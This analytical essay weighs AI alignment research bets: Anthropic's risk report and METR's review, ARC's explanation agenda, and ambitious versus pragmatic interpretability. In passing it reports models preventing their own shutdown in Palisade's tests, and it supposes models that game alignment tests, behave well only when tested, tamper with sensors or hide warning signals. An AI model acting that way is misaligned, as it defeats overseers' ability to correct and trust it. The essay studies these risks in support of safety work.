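Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in the company's models was low. The argument combines eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that Anthropic would probably stop many kinds of harm before they became catastrophic. Another is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behavior generally and that Anthropic does not know about. The report supports this claim with experience of earlier models and of training processes deliberately designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of how Anthropic trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. Evidence from inside the models comes mainly from the alignment assessment.

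The effect of a clean assessment depends on how often it would detect a real problem. Suppose a developer initially believes there is a probability $q$ that a model is severely misaligned, and that an audit detects such misalignment with probability $d$ and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the probability is

$$\frac{q(1-d)}{q(1-d)+(1-q)}.$$

Suppose $q$ is 5%. Internal tools raised the detection rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the group of AuditBench models where they helped most. A clean result would reduce the probability to 3.1% without the tools and 2.7% with them. A company's full audit involves far more work than an audit run by a small agent, so its detection rate could be much higher. A rate of 99% would reduce the probability to about 0.05%. But nobody knows the detection rate for misalignment that arises naturally and that the model has a reason to hide. In *Evidence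 about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control, and that companies may have trained their models to game the alignment tests they report.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October 2026. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version and describe their review as relatively lightweight (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

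Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but they based this mostly on what the models couldn't do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

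On METR's account, evidence from model internals adds little to the conclusion that the risk is low. That conclusion rests mainly on the models' limited ability to cause a catastrophe, and that support weakens as models become more capable. To reach the same conclusion about a more capable model, Anthropic would need much better evidence that the model isn't misaligned, which audits using tools that examine internals haven't yet provided.

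## How advocates and critics judge each program's chances

Neither program can yet show that a capable model is safe, so the case for supporting either depends partly on forecasts, which few people have published. The most detailed forecasts come from Christiano, who founded ARC and returned in 2026 as its executive director. Christiano has also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety and security committee.

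| Outcome | Stated chance | Whose judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Existing alignment and control methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman | 20–30% | Christiano, 2026 |
| Explaining what a network does is not much harder than training it to do it | Below 50% | Christiano, 2026 |
| ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before such AI makes its researchers' work obsolete | About 10% | Christiano, 2026 |
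| ARC's ambitious plans succeed | 10–20% | ARC researchers, as Matolcsi reported in 2025 |
| ARC's ambitious plans succeed | About 0% | Matolcsi, 2025 |
| Interpretability is an "incredibly big deal" | Low | Nanda, 2025 |
| Interpretability is a "medium big deal" | High | Nanda, 2025 |

Christiano uses "break down" to mean that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. Nanda attached no numbers to "low" and "high", so readers can't directly compare the two programs' odds.

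### Christiano's forecast for ARC

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano bases ARC's plan on two claims, one of which is that every surprising result of a computation has an explanation. When simulated billiard balls gather on one side of the table, or a search algorithm expected to work 1% of the time works 99% of the time, people have nearly always found out why. Christiano thinks the same is very likely true of neural networks.

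The other claim, which Christiano considers much riskier, is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found thousands of phenomena by hand and then explained them the same way. ARC hopes that gradient descent can likewise explain what it has found. Christiano thinks this is less than 50% likely.

The overall forecast of 10% is lower still because ARC also has to finish in time, and its methods have to work on models trained on real-world data. If the riskier claim had a 40% chance of being true, for instance, the 10% forecast would imply a 25% chance of everything else going right.

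Christiano expects success to cut the risk of an AI takeover "by a lot". Allowing for the chance of failure and adding some smaller benefits, Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. That is a fall of 0.4 percentage points, or 2% of the original risk. If the whole reduction came from a 10% chance of success, success would have to remove a fifth of the risk:

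$$0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.02.$$

A fifth seems low for "a lot", but the calculation leaves out two things. Someone might reach ARC's goals later even if ARC did nothing now, so ARC can take credit only for the amount by which its work raises the chance of success. Some of the 2% also comes from the smaller benefits. If $c$ is the increase in the chance of success, $f$ is the share of the risk that success removes, and $m$ is the contribution of the smaller benefits, then

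$$cf + m = 0.02.$$

If ARC's present work adds five percentage points to the chance of success, and the smaller benefits make up a quarter of the total, success has to remove 30% of the risk. Christiano doesn't publish values for $c$, $f$ or $m$. The omission matters because $m$ is roughly what ARC's program is worth if it falls short of its main goals.

Christiano described some of those smaller benefits in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2022. If ARC worked out what an explanation is and how to use one, but not a general way to find them, it might still produce algorithms that work in practice though not in the worst case. It would have a precise way to measure whether interpretability was succeeding. It might also find clear examples of behavior that nobody can efficiently explain, which would show other researchers where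 the difficulty lies.

In 2022, Christiano thought that "decisive" solutions, which would completely remove the reasons to fear a deliberate takeover, accounted for only a minority of ARC's expected impact. The 2026 forecast calls the other paths to impact "smaller". This isn't necessarily a reversal, because achieving ARC's most ambitious goals may not amount to a decisive solution in the 2022 sense. But the case for ARC now seems to depend more on full success than it did then.

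### Matolcsi's pessimism and ARC's replies

After leaving ARC in 2025, Matolcsi put the ambitious plan's chance of success at about zero, and admitted that this might sound overconfident. One reason for the figure was that the stakes are so high that even a small probability, added out of modesty, would have been an argument for returning to ARC. The figure is therefore better read as a statement of disbelief in the plan than as a measured estimate.

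The disagreement greatly affects the expected reduction in risk. If the chance of success is 1% instead of 10%, and success would still remove a fifth of the risk, the expected risk falls only from 20% to 19.96%. Greater optimism about how useful success would be couldn't make up for that tenfold lower chance, since removing the whole risk would be only five times as good as removing a fifth of it.

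Matolcsi sees a decent chance that ARC will stumble on a useful empirical technique, much as interpretability research produced sparse autoencoders. But Matolcsi doesn't think this is a good enough reason to pursue the plan, and believes ARC's researchers agree and would do something else with their careers if they were as pessimistic about the full plan as Matolcsi is.

An ARC researcher replied that the best argument for the work is an intermediate goal, rather than the full plan or lucky by-products. That goal is a formal theory of explanation developed well enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. The researcher expects such a theory to be useful for essentially the same reason that exhaustive mechanistic interpretability would be. On this view, estimating rare outputs is one of several proofs of concept, and ARC could replace it with a better application.

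Matolcsi answered that even this goal runs into a problem ARC had been putting off. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and nothing inside the network explains the fact any further. A theory of explanation has to let us treat such facts as given. But if it also lets us treat "the model behaves well whenever we test it" as given, we can't use it to detect a model that behaves well only during tests.

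After discussing this with colleagues, the ARC researcher largely conceded the point. They could think of only one application that might avoid the problem, which was estimating the probability of a formally defined catastrophe on formally defined inputs, and they didn't find it especially compelling. So the intermediate goal may be easier to reach than the full plan, but its usefulness for realistic models depends on solving another open problem.

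Christiano returned to the question in 2026 with a bolder answer. ARC now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone, and to accept without explanation only facts about where the inputs come from. It was once willing to treat "a queen is worth nine pawns" as a brute fact, but now wants to calculate how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning, more accurately than by playing out games. Christiano acknowledges that this makes the agenda look more ambitious and moves the difficulty to its early steps, but thinks it makes the later steps more plausible.

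This also makes failure easier to recognize. Christiano sees a significant probability that, if ARC's bet is going to fail, ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, a period that runs into 2027. The small AlgZoo networks are an early test. Matolcsi has named a similar test, which is to find a single method that explains several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks. Matolcsi would be extremely impressed by such a method and hopeful that it could extend to realistic models. A method for only one task would count for less. Christiano and Matolcsi would therefore learn from much the same experiment, even though their odds are far apart.

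### The pragmatic turn in interpretability

Nanda's initial forecast for interpretability was much like Christiano's for ARC. Nanda thought researchers would probably fall short of understanding everything important in a model, but that the chance of getting very far made the attempt worthwhile. By 2025 Nanda had given up that hope. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda described switching from pursuing a low chance of an enormous benefit to pursuing a high chance of a moderate one, and saw no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give robust guarantees. The interviewer, Wiblin, summarized the ambitious vision as "probably dead".

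In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explained its change of strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team was disappointed by how little progress ambitious work, including its own, had made. Most existing techniques also struggled with the behavior that now matters most, that of large models reasoning at length and acting in complex environments. Models had also become capable enough for researchers to directly study problems such as a model's awareness that it is being tested.

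The team now chooses a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, then a "proxy task" that can be measured on current models and tracks progress toward that goal. It tries the simplest methods first. Nanda said in a talk that the team had learned little from the first half of 2024, when it was improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstruct a model's internal values. It learned much more once it asked what the autoencoders could be used for. They performed worse than simple probes but were useful for finding hypotheses nobody had thought of.

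A study of models that resisted being shut down is a possible example of a moderate benefit. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, had found that models working on a set of math problems sometimes prevented their own shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. According to Wiblin's summary, a member of Nanda's team read the models' written reasoning and found that they were trying to finish the problems. Telling the models that another AI would complete the task, or that allowing the shutdown was more important, eliminated the resistance.

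This work was useful, but the team didn't need to look inside the models to do it. The team acknowledges that much of its new program isn't mechanistic interpretability, but argues that people trained in the field are good at this kind of investigation, which may well be true. Still, the pragmatic program is more likely to succeed partly because more things count as success. A funder learns little about the value of partly understanding a model's internals from an investigation that relies on the model's written reasoning.

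A 2026 critique, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that researchers doing pragmatic interpretability may take on the extra work of studying a model's internal values, only to have their results judged against black-box methods that don't require that work. Research then survives if it wins the comparison, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better. The warning about incentives is fair, but if the goal is to make a model safer, comparing the results with those of methods that take less work is right.

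### The case for still aiming at full understanding

In the same month as Nanda's talk, however, Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse models, defended full reverse engineering in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares partial methods to finding a bug by having a program print messages as it runs. Each message gives a little information, but together they can mislead. A proper debugger can show a programmer several false assumptions at once.

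Gao's other main argument is that a developer who suppresses bad behavior without knowing why the fix works has no idea when it will stop working on future systems, whereas one who understands the fix may at least get a warning. Gao thinks many pragmatic methods will definitely fail at some point, and that their users are hoping they last long enough.

Gao also argues that ambitious work has a way to measure progress. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests devised so far, so researchers use weaker tests and can gradually move to harder ones. The 2022 circuit for completing sentences with names involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. For behaviors of roughly similar complexity, the sparse models need about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because the newer circuits come from models trained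 to be simple. The next target might be a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. Building it could teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

Gao gives no odds and concedes that full understanding "might not even be possible". One commenter thought it clearly wasn't, because answering even one question about a model with certainty requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in it changes the answer, and that requires knowing the whole model. The commenter argued that strong but uncertain arguments face the same difficulty, because networks often compensate when a part is removed. The commenter still wanted ambitious projects to continue, since they may be more likely to produce new tools and to apply to very different AI systems.

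Another commenter thought the ambitious approach could eventually achieve more. Pragmatic methods mostly find a warning signal and then try to reduce it, which gives models an incentive to hide whatever triggers it. Deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause. This commenter would call a research direction promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. By that standard, the slow progress that disappointed Nanda's team is weaker evidence against the ambitious aim, although ten years may be too long to wait.

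### Whether the bets fail together

Supporting both ARC and ambitious interpretability gives less protection against failure if they are likely to fail for the same reason. Christiano argued in 2022 that they probably would. For example, a model might predict that a person's face will appear on a security camera because it expects a person to be there, or because it expects someone to tamper with the camera. In the simplest case, one neuron represents the belief that a person is present. Interpretability researchers would want to find that neuron, and ARC would need it to tell the two reasons apart. Real models probably represent the belief in a more complicated way, but both programs would still have to find that representation.

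One program could also fail while the other succeeds. ARC might succeed by using structure that no person could follow, and an explanation that convinces people may be too imprecise for an algorithm to calculate with. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says he would judge both programs in the same way but considers ARC's approach significantly more likely to work. Christiano directs ARC, and the post also advertises jobs there.

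How much a shared obstacle matters depends on whether it is the main one. Give ARC a 10% chance and ambitious interpretability 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration. If the two were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 14.5%. Now let both depend on explanations being feasible to find, and let them be independent otherwise:

| Chance that explanations are feasible to find | Chance that at least one program succeeds |
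|---|---|
| 40% | 13.8% |
| 12% | 10.8% |

In the 40% case, most of the difficulty comes from things other than feasibility, so interpretability adds almost as much as it would if it were independent. In the 12% case, feasibility accounts for nearly all of the difficulty, so interpretability adds less than one percentage point to ARC's 10%. Christiano's "less than 50-50" is closer to the 40% case. But both programs could also run out of time if broadly superhuman AI arrives soon, which makes them more likely to fail together.

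Pragmatic interpretability has less in common with ARC. Christiano thinks pragmatic interpretability could fail along with most current alignment research. This could happen if highly capable models learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers adjust the details, or if developers detect a problem but have no good way to fix it. Christiano designed ARC's approach for such a failure and calls it a backup plan.

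One obstacle could still defeat both programs. In the 2022 post, Christiano considered the possibility that no efficient method can distinguish an action that keeps people safe from one that tampers with the sensors so that people only appear safe. In that case, even a probe trained on perfectly labeled examples would fail to tell the two apart. He knew of no strong argument that such a method always exists, and of no convincing counterexample.

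The programs can also help each other. Hilton has suggested that the matching sampling principle could formally define mechanistic interpretability in a way tied to its practical value. Interpretability researchers could then use ARC's standard to judge their explanations even if ARC never found an efficient way to produce them.

### Three choices for a funder

A funder might support ARC's research, which has a small chance of a large gain, practical tools, which have a better chance of a modest gain, or some of each. The table assumes a takeover risk of 20% and the same cost for every choice. The first row simplifies Christiano's forecast by ignoring the smaller benefits. The figures for practical tools are invented because nobody has published a comparable estimate. They show what such tools would have to achieve to match ARC.

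| Choice | Chance of success | Risk after success | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's full plan | 10% | 16% | 19.6% |
| Practical tools | 80% | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Half the money for each | 5% and 40% | 16% and 19.5% | 19.6% |

The third row assumes that halving the money halves each chance of success and that the gains add up.

A funder who cares only about avoiding a takeover has no reason to prefer the safer choice in this example, because a one-in-ten chance of lowering the risk to 16% leaves the same overall probability of takeover as lowering it to 19.6% for certain. Someone who instead needs visible results within a year or two would reasonably prefer the practical tools.

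The two estimates aren't equally reliable. ARC's 10% might be 1%, which would cut the expected gain by 90%. An 80% chance of a modest gain from interpretability is easier to check against experience, because practical tools already exist. The main uncertainty is whether better audits of today's models would lower the risk from much more capable ones at all.

Christiano gives a strong argument for the modest choice. Developers of modern AI systems don't push existing safety methods to their limits, and they could probably make takeover much less likely by pushing them harder. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could in principle prevent a takeover but that one happens anyway because companies apply them badly. He calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. Another commenter on the same post doubted that any technique now in use could work for much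 more capable systems. If that is right, the starting risk is higher and a backup plan is worth more. Removing 2% of a 60% risk lowers it by 1.2 percentage points, three times as much as removing 2% of a 20% risk.

A mix becomes better than either choice alone if the first researchers in a field achieve more than later ones. For example, if half the money bought 70% of each program's gain, the mix would lower the expected risk to 19.44%. This matters because the two fields differ in size. ARC lists five full-time researchers, including Christiano and Hilton, while the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that pragmatic interpretability has the equivalent of 30 to 60 people working full-time. If Christiano's forecast is right and five people can lower the risk by 0.4 percentage points, a field of 45 would have to lower it by 3.6 points to achieve as much per person.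 However, ARC plans to grow, and these averages don't show what the next person hired would add.

Timing also favors a mix of approaches. Christiano says that existing alignment work gives researchers more time to develop new approaches, probably months or years rather than decades. ARC's 10% is the chance of finishing before a deadline, so practical tools that postponed the deadline would raise that chance, even if they eventually stopped working.

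A funder can also pay for ARC's work in stages. If a three-year program has a 90% chance of failing, and half the failures become obvious after one year, a funder who stops when failure is obvious pays for an average of 2.1 years instead of three, without reducing the chance of success. Smaller tests can help too. ARC promised at least $100,000 in prizes for its estimation contest on random networks. A similar contest on trained networks would give a funder more evidence about the 10% chance of success.
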